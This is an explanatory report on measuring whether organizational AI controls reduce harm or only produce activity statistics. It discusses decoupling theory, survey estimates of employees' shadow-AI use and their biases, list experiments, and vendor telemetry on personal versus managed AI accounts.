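# Measuring Whether Organizational AI Controls Change Behavior or Only Paperwork

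## What are organizational AI controls, and what would it mean for one to work?

Organizational AI controls are the rules, training courses, tool restrictions, review steps and records that companies and public bodies use to try to limit harm from their own use of artificial intelligence. The harm can be a leak, as when a clerk pastes a citizen's health details into a public chatbot, or an error, as when a client receives a letter with figures that the software invented. On 1 December, Denmark's data protection authority announced in *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (Datatilsynet, 2026) that it had increased its focus on such leaks after many breach reports. A day later, B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026) described a rising number of reports from Danish public employees about citizens' data shared with services like ChatGPT.

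Most controls also generate statistics, which can improve even if staff behavior stays the same. So evaluating any control means finding out both whether it changes what people do and whether less harm follows.

### The common controls

An acceptable-use policy is a written statement of what staff may and may not do with AI. A typical line is "customer data goes only into the approved assistant". An approved-tool list names the products that the policy permits, for instance a single assistant that staff reach through managed accounts, which the employer provides and can administer. Shadow AI is any other AI that people use for work, including an approved product used through a personal account. Training explains the rules, perhaps in a half-hour online course with a quiz at the end.

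Blocks depend less on the employee's cooperation than those three do. A company can set its network to refuse any connection to an unapproved chatbot. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software is more selective. It detects sensitive data leaving the organization and may stop it. For example, if an employee pastes a column of credit-card numbers into a chat window, the software can show a warning and prevent the numbers from being sent.

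Human review requires a person to check the AI's output before it is used, as when a lawyer reads an AI-drafted contract before the client sees it. Incident reporting is a procedure for staff to tell their employer when something has gone wrong, and for the employer to tell a regulator where the law requires it. The Danish reports are an example.

Logs are automatic records of who used which tool and when, sometimes with the whole conversation. They are often subject to legal rules. *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* (Hartholt, 2026) reports that when Dutch officials prepare policy with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, their chats can become public under the country's open-government law. Deleting the chats can also have legal consequences, and government bodies still lack practical guidelines on this.

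### Four links between a rule and less harm

For any of these controls to reduce harm, four things have to happen in order. The control must exist on paper. It must then operate, meaning that the course runs, the filter is switched on, or the reviewer has the draft. Behavior must then change, and harm must fall as a result.

The last two links, changed behavior and reduced harm, are both defined by comparison with what would have happened without the control. If nobody in an office pastes customer data into a public chatbot, the rule against it may be effective, or the office may have no work for which a chatbot is useful.

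A control works in the full sense when harm is lower than it would have been without the control, and in a weaker sense when it changes behavior. Changes in behavior are worth measuring because behavior is usually easier to observe than harm, but they reduce harm only to the extent that the earlier behavior was causing it.

The third link differs from one control to the next. For a block, it depends on whether the blocked employee returns to the approved assistant or switches to a personal phone. For human review, it depends on whether the reviewer finds the errors. Incident reports and logs don't stop a mistake as it happens, but they may reduce harm later if the organization fixes a weakness that a report revealed or if staff take more care because they know a record exists.

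Three kinds of measures cover the links in the chain. Activity measures cover the first two links and track whether the organization carried out a control, such as by counting courses completed or logs kept. Behavior measures cover the third link and track what people did, such as the share who put customer data into an unapproved tool. Outcome measures cover the fourth link and track harm, such as data breaches or damaging errors.

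Quiz scores and surveys about future intentions are popular metrics that can look like measures of behavior but aren't. A quiz score measures what employees know, and a survey about their intentions measures what they are willing to tell their employer. In the neighboring field of security training, Leiden University researchers' 2024 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that training clearly raised knowledge and improved attitudes but barely changed behavior, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

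### Where the chain breaks

Sociologists described the gap between rules and conduct long before organizations had AI policies. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organization's formal structure, its blueprint of offices, policies and programs, from its day-to-day work. Field research repeatedly found that people often broke the rules and that many decisions went unimplemented, although prevailing theory assumed that the work followed the blueprint.

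Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling. They argued that an organization takes many of its rules from outside because laws, professions and public opinion treat those rules as the mark of a properly run organization. The rules are general, so following them to the letter often gets in the way of particular tasks, but dropping them would damage the organization's good standing. The organization therefore keeps the rules, leaves staff to sort out the work informally, and avoids close inspection, which would put the mismatch on record.

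In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement. If they are right, organizations with decoupled controls will have many measures of activity and few of behavior or outcomes, and will prefer it that way. But their argument is theoretical and ends by proposing studies to test it. Behavior and harm are also hard to measure, so an organization with no outcome data on its AI policy may be avoiding that data or may not know how to collect it.

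The policy-practice gap is the case in which a rule exists but people do not follow it. Dutch local government is an example from outside AI. In 2017 the Dutch Data Protection Authority alerted municipalities that they were publishing citizens' personal data online and told them to take more care. In July 2026 the broadcaster NOS and the news program Nieuwsuur still found hundreds of such documents online, containing addresses, phone numbers and even passport numbers (*Dutch municipalities still leaking citizen data*, NL Times, 2026). *Dutch councils still publishing residents' personal data* (Quell, 2026) reports 255 documents containing citizen service numbers, the Dutch national identification number, and adds that the authority thinks the true scale is probably larger. The instruction had not ended the practice after nine years, though it may have reduced it. Finding out would require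 a count from 2017 made by the same method.

A control can also fail while everyone complies. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the familiar account of decoupling leaves out a more prevalent and more consequential form, a gap between means and ends. In this form, people follow the rule but harm does not fall. For example, a firm's lawyers might follow a rule to read and initial every AI-drafted contract, but read each one as they would a trusted colleague's draft and miss an invented clause.

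Bromley and Powell argue that when organizations monitor and evaluate activities whose means have an unclear relation to their ends, internal structures grow more complex, reform never stops, and resources drift away from core goals. With AI, the law firm might find that errors still get out, add a second reviewer, and then add a form on which that reviewer confirms the review, without ever learning how many errors either reviewer catches. Bromley and Powell base their claim that the means-ends gap is the more common one on a critical reading of earlier research, so it is better taken as a reason to look for the gap than as an estimate of how often it occurs.

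Research on corporate social responsibility has run into the same problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (*Journal of Management Studies*, 2024) calls on researchers to study how companies' programs affect the environment and society, not only whether companies implement them.

The remedy depends on which gap an organization has. Enforcing a rule or making it easier to follow can narrow a policy-practice gap. If the rule doesn't address the cause of the harm, stricter enforcement increases compliance without reducing the harm.

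### Why organizations adopt controls

Safety is only one reason organizations adopt controls. Meyer and Rowan used the example of No Smoking signs. A building needs them even if nobody enforces them, because without them the owner risks charges of negligence and even closure by the state. Similarly, they argued, insurers and courts come to see employers who provide no medical facilities for their workers as negligent, which raises those employers' premiums and legal liability. They also noted that managers commission economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes, but that help to show the procedure was prudent if the plan fails.

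A company may write an AI policy because an insurer asks for one in a questionnaire, a large client insists on it, or a law requires it. After a leak, the company can present the policy as evidence of reasonable care. The policy can serve all of these purposes even if no employee acts differently.

Such a company is not necessarily acting in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan held that the confidence these ceremonies create is "in no way fraudulent", since people who are committed to an organization also work backstage to make things come out right. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where the response developed locally, without coordination across the firm, it could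 be deliberate or could simply emerge. An AI rule could become empty without anyone intending it if, for example, the legal department writes the rule, the IT department picks the assistant, and the sales team then discovers that the assistant can't open its spreadsheets.

A company's motive for adopting a control doesn't determine whether the control works, either. DLP software that a company bought to please its insurer stops the same credit-card numbers as software that it bought out of conviction. But motive does influence what the company measures. Someone who needs to show an auditor that a control exists and runs needs activity measures, and has little reason to measure the control's effect.

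Once people watch a number, it easily becomes a target, and Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, then applies: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* traces this wording to Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) discusses audits of British universities, which in her account examined the institution's provision for education more than the education itself. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reports that Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and in 2026 began tracking on internal leaderboards how many tokens, the units of data that AI models process, its employees consumed. Some employees then set AI agents to work on unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, even though Amazon had told staff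 that the figures would not count in performance evaluations. Amazon dropped the leaderboard in May and, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, began tracking useful AI-generated code instead. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, quotes an October memo in which an Amazon vice president called token counts "deeply flawed" but still thought that the company's usage metrics correlated well with the outputs that matter. Once some people can raise a number without doing the thing it stands for, a rise in the number no longer shows that more of the thing is happening.

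### One rule, followed through all four links

A company with 1,000 employees might adopt the rule "customer data goes only into the approved assistant". The rationale is that the employer has a contract with that assistant's supplier and can administer the accounts, but cannot reach data in an employee's personal account.

Suppose 970 employees have ticked a box to confirm that they read the policy. The company has a record of those confirmations, but it doesn't know how many of them did read the policy or how many would recognize customer data in practice. Most people would recognize a list of names and account numbers as customer data, but fewer might recognize a complaint email from which they had deleted the name and left the street address.

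Once the rule is in operation, the company can count managed accounts, completed courses and the pastes that its DLP software blocked. If the software blocked 60 pastes in January and 20 in June, the drop could have several explanations. Staff may have learned the rule. They may instead have learned that the software runs only on work laptops, and switched to their phones. Or a manager with a target for fewer blocked pastes may have loosened the filter.

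The relevant measure of behavior is the share of employees who put customer data into an unapproved tool in a given month. The company can estimate it from telemetry, the usage data that networks, browsers and devices record automatically, or from an anonymous staff survey. Telemetry from company systems misses private phones on private connections, while the survey depends on employees' candor and ability to recognize customer data. Even a perfect figure would not show why the share changed. If it fell from 10% to 6%, the rule may have caused the drop, or the approved assistant may have improved so much over the same months that few people wanted another tool. To distinguish these explanations, the company needs a control group of comparable employees who are not subject to the rule.

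For harm, the company can count the customer-data breaches it traces to AI tools, but it first has to decide where harm begins. The Danish breach reports concern the sharing of the data itself, so one pasted record counts whether or not a stranger ever sees it. By that definition, the fourth link is very close to the third. If harm means the fraud or lost contract that follows, many pastes may cause none, and the company will struggle to trace those that do. A count of reports also rises both when staff leak more and when they report more of their leaks.

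The number of leaks also varies by chance. Suppose that without the rule the company would average two damaging leaks a year, each independent of the others. Under the standard (Poisson) model for rare events, the probability of a year with one leak or none would be about 41%, so a single good year after the rule came in is weak evidence that it works. Even perfect compliance might not change the total. If most customer data escapes through misaddressed emails, or if the approved assistant can open files that the person asking isn't authorized to see, data can keep leaking even when all 1,000 employees always follow the rule.

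## How many employees use AI against the rules, and how well can surveys tell?

Surveys of employees by several vendors and one university team in 2025 and 2026 estimate that from about a quarter to four fifths break their employer's AI rules. The estimates differ mostly because the surveys counted different things and asked different groups of people. All of them also rely on people admitting to something their employer may punish.

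### The main surveys

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an academic study that KPMG, which sells consulting services, helped to fund. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The workplace results come from the more than 32,000 respondents who had jobs, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Among those who used AI at work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke policies or guidelines, 56% had used it without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it.

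The other estimates come mostly from companies with something to sell. *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), by 1Password, which sells tools for managing logins, reports that 27% of employees have used unapproved AI applications. Lenovo, the computer maker, found that between one-fifth and one-third of workers use AI outside the IT department's oversight, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. BlackFog, which sells software against data theft, found 49%, according to Williams (2026), *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*. A survey by the news site Cybernews found 59%, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*.

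The highest figures are 66% from the software company PagerDuty (Janke, 2026, *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*), 76% from the career platform Resume Now (Human Resources Director, 2026, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*), and 80% from the security company UpGuard (reported by TechIntelPro).

| Sponsor | Who answered | What the question counted | Result | Source |
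|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 5,200 desk workers in six countries, 1,901 of them in IT or security; 2025 | AI applications the company had not bought or approved | 27% | 1Password |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time staff at organizations with 1,000 or more workers, 12 countries; December 2025 to January 2026 | AI use outside the IT department's oversight | 20% to 33% | Human Resources Director |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Workers who use AI, 47 countries; November 2024 to January 2025 | "Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines", ever | 44% | Gillespie and colleagues |
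| BlackFog | 2,000 staff at companies with more than 500 employees, UK and US; November 2025 | AI tools the employer had not approved | 49% | Williams |
| Cybernews | 1,003 employed US adults; August 2025 | AI tools the employer had not approved | 59% | Journal of Accountancy |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT, companies with revenue of $500 million or more, four countries; April 2026 | AI use despite a belief that company policy did not permit it, ever | 66% | Janke |
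| Resume Now | 1,020 employees; May 2026 | "Personally sourced" AI tools used for work | 76% | Human Resources Director |

### Why the estimates differ

Sampling error explains little of the spread in survey estimates. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

Question wording explains much more. A worker who uses a private ChatGPT account at a firm with no AI rules counts toward Resume Now's 76% without having broken a rule. That case may be common, because 52% of the same respondents said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. PagerDuty's question depends on what employees believe the policy is, so it counts people who wrongly think a tool is banned and misses people who have never heard of the ban. There are many such people, since almost one in five employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey did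 not know whether their organization had a policy on generative AI.

Another gap is the use of approved products through personal accounts, which also counts as shadow AI. BlackFog asked about this separately, and 34% of its respondents used free versions of tools that their company had approved. The published figures don't show how many of them were also among the 49% who used unapproved tools, so the combined share could be anywhere from 49% (if all of them were) to 83% (if none were).

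The same survey answers can give very different percentages, and the choice of base can matter as much as the question. The 44% in the Melbourne study is a share of AI users, and 27% of employees said they never used AI at work, so the share of all employees is about 32% (0.73 × 0.44). The 44% also includes people who had broken a policy only "rarely". Counting only those who had done so at least "sometimes" gives 31% of AI users, or about 23% of all employees.

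Asking whether employees have ever broken the rules inflates the figure further, and more so each year. Suppose every employee has a 5% chance of breaking the AI rule in any given month, independently of earlier months. Then 5% will have broken it in the past month, 46% in the past year, and 71% in the past two years. Several of these surveys set no time limit, so their results should rise over time even at companies where rule-breaking is steady.

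Survey results also depend on who answers. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* describes a TrustedTech survey in which 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, compared with 31% of employees below that level. At those rates, a sample with one decision-maker in ten would give an overall figure of 34%, and a sample with equal numbers of both would give 48%. UpGuard's respondents included security leaders, 90% of whom reported using shadow AI, which may help explain why its figure is the highest.

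Survey sponsors that sell products to address unauthorized AI use benefit from alarming results. This doesn't explain why some estimates are higher than others, since the 27% also comes from a vendor, but it does seem to influence how sponsors present their numbers. 1Password found that 94% of respondents whose company had an AI policy reported following it, including 37% who did so only "most of the time". 1Password interpreted the 37% as people who deliberately ignore the rules when convenient, but someone who once pasted the wrong paragraph by accident could also truthfully answer "most of the time".

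### Which comparisons are valid

The difference between 1Password's 27% in 2025 and PagerDuty's 66% in 2026 isn't evidence of growth, because the surveys differ in their questions, countries and kinds of employer. The rise from 22% to 27% between 1Password's own 2024 and 2025 surveys isn't evidence of a trend either, because the wording changed. In 2024, 22% of employees admitted to "knowingly violating" their company's rules on generative AI. The 2025 survey asked about using applications without approval, which employees can do without knowing that a rule exists.

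Comparisons within one survey are more reliable. The Melbourne team asked people in every country the same professionally translated question during the same weeks. The country summaries by University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) give 56% for China and 44% for Australia. With about 1,000 respondents per country, that gap is too large to be sampling error. It could still reflect stricter policies, heavier use of AI or greater candor in one country, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

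Gillespie and colleagues report that rule-breaking and similar conduct, such as uploading company data to public tools, was more common where employees said their organization banned generative AI (67%) than where a policy guided its use (56%) or there was no policy (33%). They infer that outright bans may be ineffective, but that conclusion could be wrong even if the comparison is sound.

But these are percentages of AI users, and a ban may change who uses AI. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. At the firm without a policy, 70 employees use AI and 33% of them misuse it, which makes 23 people. At the firm with a ban, 20 use AI and 67% of them misuse it, which makes 13. The firm with the ban has twice the misuse rate but 10 fewer people misusing AI. It is equally possible that misuse led to the ban, for example after a bad year for leaks. The survey therefore can't show what effect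 the bans had.

### Why people may hide their use

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that other people would view favorably. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) examined in *Underreporting of AI Use* whether this bias could explain why surveys of AI use in the same setting disagree by up to 40 percentage points. In their survey of 338 university students, about 60% reported using AI themselves, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did.

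The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* explains the reasoning behind this indirect questioning. Every respondent belongs to the group that the others are describing, so the two averages should agree. When the researchers showed undergraduates the gap between the averages and asked them to explain it, the students mostly pointed to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work.

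KQED notes that students may be underreporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both, so the 30-point gap is not a measure of lying. Overestimating would be easy, since students are more likely to notice a classmate who talks about ChatGPT than one who never opens it.

The Melbourne study has a similar pair of numbers that are even harder to interpret. Among employees who use AI, 47% said they had used it in ways that could be considered inappropriate, and 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. The 63% is not an estimate of how many people misuse AI, because in an office of 20 people, one indiscreet colleague can give the other 19 something to report.

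Employees have reasons to hide their AI use. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) used a money-burning game, a standard economic experiment in which players can destroy one another's earnings, to test how people treat users of language models. The paper suggests that the penalty at work may be subtler, such as a lower performance rating or exclusion from a project. It also notes that participants could not stay silent about their AI use, whereas a person who wants to conceal it would probably just not mention it. This limitation applies to surveys as well.

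Employees who hide their AI use from a manager may still report it to a researcher. The 61% who avoided revealing their AI use at work did reveal it in an anonymous survey. Gillespie and colleagues still think their figures may understate misuse, because anonymity doesn't remove the wish to look good. A survey that an employer runs on its own staff probably understates it more, since respondents have to trust that the employer can't trace their answers. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than ask and risk hearing that it wasn't allowed.

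Employees may also overreport their AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that this might happen where employers want staff to use AI, and Imas agreed that context matters. The Amazon employees who ran pointless tasks to raise their usage scores had an incentive to overreport. In the same questionnaire, an employee may exaggerate how often she uses the approved assistant and leave out the unapproved one, and both errors would make the company's rollout look more successful.

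The most direct way to test survey answers is to compare them with a record of what each respondent actually did. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, base their review of the size of social desirability bias mainly on studies that had such records. For shadow AI, the obvious record is a company network log, but it misses laptops outside the network and AI models that run entirely on the user's machine (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). An employee who truthfully reported using a chatbot at home would therefore appear to be exaggerating.

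### Asking without asking: the list experiment

A list experiment lets people report a behavior without revealing that they did it. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus "I used an unapproved AI tool", and also reports only the number. Nobody can tell from an answer of 2 which two statements are true.

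Suppose the first group reports 1.9 true statements on average and the second reports 2.3. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the four harmless statements should contribute about 1.9 in both. The remaining 0.4 comes from the fifth statement. Each person adds either 0 or 1 for it, so an average of 0.4 means that 40% used an unapproved tool.

The calculation depends on two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that respondents count the sensitive statement truthfully. If a quarter of the real users left it out, the 40% estimate would be only three-quarters of the true share, which would be 53%. The second is that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how respondents answer the other four. If it made one respondent in ten nervous enough to leave out a harmless item, the estimate would fall by 10 points.

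The choice of harmless statements also matters, because someone for whom all four are true and who used an unapproved tool has to answer 5, which reveals the tool use. If each statement is true of just under half the staff, independently of the others, all four are true of about 5% of people. Designers reduce the problem by including statements that are rarely both true of the same person, such as "I worked from home all week" and "I ate in the office canteen".

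This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation unrelated to AI. With 1,000 respondents in two groups of 500 and the independent statements just described, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 40% runs from about 27% to 53%. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give an interval of 37% to 43%. The list experiment would need nearly 19 times as many respondents to match that.

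If a third of employees who break the rules deny it when asked directly, a survey will put a true rate of 40% at about 27%. A larger sample narrows the interval around 27% but doesn't correct the error. A list experiment is therefore worth using when a researcher expects heavy concealment and can survey many thousands of people.

A list experiment is a poor way for one company to check whether a control worked. If a company with 1,000 employees surveyed all of them this way before and after a new rule, the measured change would be uncertain by roughly 18 percentage points in either direction. The company could not distinguish a real fall in prohibited AI use from 40% to 30% from no change.

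The technique doesn't guarantee honest answers either. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that methods for reducing social desirability bias sometimes confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive. A statement about unapproved AI placed among four about lunch and commuting might have either effect.

### When managers know

In many workplaces, the rule on AI use is unclear because the people responsible for enforcing it don't object to violations, yet the surveys so far treat the rule as fixed and count who breaks it. *Shadow AI Is the Silent Data Risk Taking Over Workplaces* reports that 57% of the Cybernews respondents who used unapproved AI tools said their direct manager knew and supported it, and another 16% said their manager didn't care.

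The 59% headline figure includes about 34% of all surveyed employees who used unapproved tools with their manager's support and another 9% whose manager was indifferent. That leaves about 16% who used them without either. Only 10% of all respondents said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI, so even if all of them broke the ban, they would account for 10 of the 59 points.

These are employees' accounts of their managers, and people who break a rule have a motive to believe that their manager doesn't mind. Asking the managers would be a useful check. In the same survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools themselves, so some of them would have little standing to object.

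PagerDuty's survey suggests much stricter enforcement. Among employees who had used AI outside company policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning or disciplinary action. Combined with the 66% who had used AI against what they took to be policy, that would mean almost a third of office staff at these large companies had faced formal consequences over AI. Janke describes the base of the 66% both as all office professionals and as those who have used AI, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is high enough to doubt. Checking personnel files could confirm or refute it. Some of the difference from Cybernews's results may be real, since Cybernews surveyed US employees of any kind and PagerDuty surveyed only those at companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

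For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one organization reported no shadow AI, which it attributed to blocking unapproved tools early. Some interviewees at the others estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it, and one admitted to preparing a technical report with it.

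Several organizations had chosen to tolerate employees' use of AI against the rules. One interviewee expected to block public tools only after staff had a corporate version. Others preferred to monitor use, because a ban would move it to personal phones where they couldn't see it. Some had formal procedures that let people obtain an exception and accept the risk. Senior leaders' enthusiasm for AI also served as unofficial permission to experiment. These arrangements come close to the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

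The sample suits this kind of question better than estimating prevalence. The researchers deliberately chose sectors and senior roles rather than a representative sample, so the figure of 26 out of 27 can't be generalized to all organizations. Leaders can also report only what they know about, so the organization that blocked early may have no shadow AI, or its employees may be using it on their private phones.

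It is not always clear whether a use of AI is approved. Interviewees described suppliers switching on AI features inside software the organization had already approved, and employees using approved tools with data they were entitled to see, but in ways nobody had assessed. A survey question about "unapproved tools" would miss both.

The number of violations is a poor measure of whether a control changed behavior. A company can reduce violations by adding ChatGPT to its approved-tool list, or create hundreds by writing its first policy, while employees keep pasting the same material. An employee whose manager encourages the use of a banned tool may also honestly answer on a survey that she has broken no rule.

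It is more useful to ask about the conduct without mentioning the rule: "In the past month, did you put customer data into an AI tool through a personal account?" The answers stay comparable when the policy changes. A second question, about whether the respondent's manager knew, helps because use that managers know about calls for a different remedy from use they don't know about. If most of those who did it say their manager knew, another reminder to staff is unlikely to help, and the company has to decide with its managers whether it wants the rule at all.

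## Does wider use of approved tools mean less risk?

Many employers respond to shadow AI by supplying an approved assistant and counting how many people use it. A rising count shows that the rollout is reaching staff, but it is weak evidence that risk is falling, because employees can adopt the approved tool and keep using others, and because some harms occur inside approved tools. In the largest set of network telemetry, the share of AI users on personal accounts fell sharply in a year, while the number of such users probably rose.

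### How companies count adoption

The simplest adoption figure is the number of licences, which measures purchases rather than use. A second is the number of active users, meaning people who opened the tool at least once in a week or month, so someone who asked it one question counts as much as someone who works in it all day. A third is the share of AI use that goes through managed accounts, measured in users, prompts or traffic.

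The share of prompts sent through managed accounts comes closest to measuring shadow AI, but it can improve while the risk stays the same. Suppose a company's staff send 9,000 prompts a month through managed accounts and 1,000 through personal ones, and 50 of the personal prompts contain customer data. The managed share is 90%. If managed prompts double to 18,000 and nothing else changes, the share rises to about 95%, but staff still paste customer data into personal accounts 50 times a month.

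Counting users instead of prompts has the opposite weakness. *Shadow AI Is a Concentration Problem, and Broad Policy Misses It* (Schulze, 2026) reports telemetry from the security company Akamai in which the top 5% of users used AI at 12 times the rate of other staff. At that ratio, they account for about 39% of all use. If these heavy users were the ones who didn't switch, a company could move 95% of its AI users to managed accounts and still leave more than a third of the activity on unmanaged ones.

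The data come from the assistant's administration console and from security software on the company's network, which can distinguish a company login to ChatGPT from a personal one. As described earlier, the network software misses private phones, off-network laptops and locally run models. Canale and Soulis add that traffic may pass through an aggregator, a service that resells many AI models over one connection, or through a relay whose name doesn't identify it as an AI service. Nearly all these gaps hide unapproved use, while the console records managed accounts on any device, so telemetry tends to overstate the approved share.

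### Netskope's figures and their denominators

Netskope sells network security software, including tools for data loss prevention and for blocking AI applications, so it gains when customers believe that AI is leaking their data and that such controls help. Its figures come from customers' anonymized traffic between October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both rose from 4% to 9%.

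The share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, but the number of AI users in the average organization tripled, so the number using personal accounts rose by about 80%. For every 100 AI users at the start, 78 used personal accounts. A year later, 141 of 300 did. The share would have had to fall to 26% for the number to stay level. This calculation is rough because Netskope averages over organizations that grew at different speeds.

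Prompts rose sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month per organization, and detected data violations doubled to an average of 223 a month. A violation here means that someone sent an AI application data that the organization's policy forbids. Source code made up 42% of them, regulated data such as health and financial records 32%, and intellectual property 16%. (ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* gives 54% for regulated data, but that figure describes personal cloud apps in general.)

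The same doubling looks like progress or deterioration, depending on the denominator:

| Figure | Change over the year | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total violations | Doubled | Is more sensitive data leaving the organization? |
| Violations per AI user | Fell by a third (2 ÷ 3) | Does the average user break the rule less often? |
| Violations per prompt | Fell by two-thirds (2 ÷ 6) | Is any one prompt less likely to contain sensitive data? |

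For harm, the total matters most. A leaked patient record does no less damage because colleagues sent thousands of harmless prompts that month.

The violation rate per user comes closer to measuring whether a control changed behavior, but it also changes when the mix of users changes. For example, 100 early users might commit 90 violations a month. A year later they still commit 90, and 200 newcomers, who mostly use AI to polish emails, commit another 90. Violations have doubled and the rate per user has fallen by a third, as in the telemetry, but nobody has become more careful. The rate per prompt is even easier to dilute, because an employee who splits one request into six short ones lowers it without changing what data leaves the company.

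All three figures also count only what the software caught. Netskope reports that half of organizations have no enforceable data protection policy for AI applications, so sensitive data can leave those organizations undetected, and it infers that the true increase was larger than twofold. That is possible, but the true increase could also have been smaller. If the software caught 60% of violations at the start and 40% at the end, because AI use grew fastest where there were no filters, then actual violations tripled and the rate per user didn't fall. If it caught 25% at the start and 50% at the end, actual violations didn't rise, and the rate per user fell by two-thirds. Incident counts have the same weakness, because they depend on the recording rate, the share of real incidents that the organization records.

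Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret. On average, 3% of AI users committed violations, but in the quarter of organizations with the most violations, 13% did, and those organizations recorded 2,100 incidents a month. They may have more careless staff or filters that catch more of the violations.

Counts can also mix leaks with blocked attempts. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, describes a 93% increase in employees attempting to upload sensitive data. A company needs to count the attempts a filter stopped, where the control worked, separately from the uploads that went through, where it failed.

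### What newer telemetry adds

The decline in personal account use seems to have stopped. *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes Netskope's July report, which covers June 2025 to July 2026. Shadow AI declined as companies introduced managed tools, leveled off around March 2026, and has since begun to edge up. By then 30% of AI users used only personal applications and another 14% used both personal and managed ones. In manufacturing, Netskope Threat Labs (2026) found in November that personal use had fallen from 75% to 55% of AI users in a year, while use of both had risen from 9% to 25%.

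| Data | Personal accounts | Managed accounts | Both | Managed-account users who also used personal ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors, October 2024 to October 2025 | 78% → 47% | 25% → 62% | 4% → 9% | 16% → 15% |
| All sectors, July 2026 report | 44% | 70% | 14% | 20% |
| Manufacturing, November 2026 report | 75% → 55% | 35% → 70% | 9% → 25% | 26% → 36% |

The last column is the overlap divided by the managed share. The totals in the second row follow from the published 30% and 14%.

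The first two rows can't be read as one trend from 47% to 44%, because the two reports must have counted different applications, people or customers. In the earlier data, 15% of all employees in the average organization used AI applications each month. In the July data, 34% used them each week in mid-2025, and 59% did a year later. A weekly share can't exceed the monthly share in the same population. The leveling-off in March is more reliable because it comes from a single report.

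### Replacement or addition?

The case for supplying an approved assistant is that people turn to personal accounts because they have nothing else, and will stop once they do. The manufacturing figures allow a partial test, because they also give AI users as a share of all users, which rose from 40% to 67%. Out of every 100 employees, then:

- 30 used personal accounts at the start of the year, and 37 at the end;
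- 14 used managed accounts at the start, and 47 at the end;
- 26 relied on personal accounts alone at the start, and 20 at the end;
- 4 used both at the start, and 17 at the end.

Managed accounts probably replaced personal ones for some people, since the group that used only personal accounts shrank even as AI use spread. But the total number of people using personal accounts grew, and more than a third of the people with managed accounts kept or opened a personal one. That share is a minimum because telemetry misses use on phones.

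Netskope Threat Labs interprets the overlap as employees moving between accounts while they explore new tools, and recommends that companies approve new applications faster. Employees may also keep a personal account for questions they don't want their employer to read. That would require a different remedy, because faster approval wouldn't give them privacy.

Using both approved and personal AI tools doesn't necessarily mean an employee is leaking data. They might put contracts into the approved assistant and ask a personal one for gift ideas, which a rule about customer data would allow. The trend also doesn't show what effect the managed accounts had. Some of the new users might never have used AI without them, and companies that buy licences often block personal accounts in the same month. To separate these effects, a company would have to follow the same people before and after they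 received an account and compare them with colleagues still waiting for one.

### The risks that stay inside approved tools

Even if approved tools completely replaced unapproved ones, two of the main harms would remain. One is oversharing, when an AI service shows people information they have no right to see. Netskope's customers detected an average of 12 such cases a week per organization in mid-2025 and 31 a year later, according to Lagonsin. In the most affected quarter of organizations, the number rose from 72 to 206. The report connects the increase to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside data and tools.

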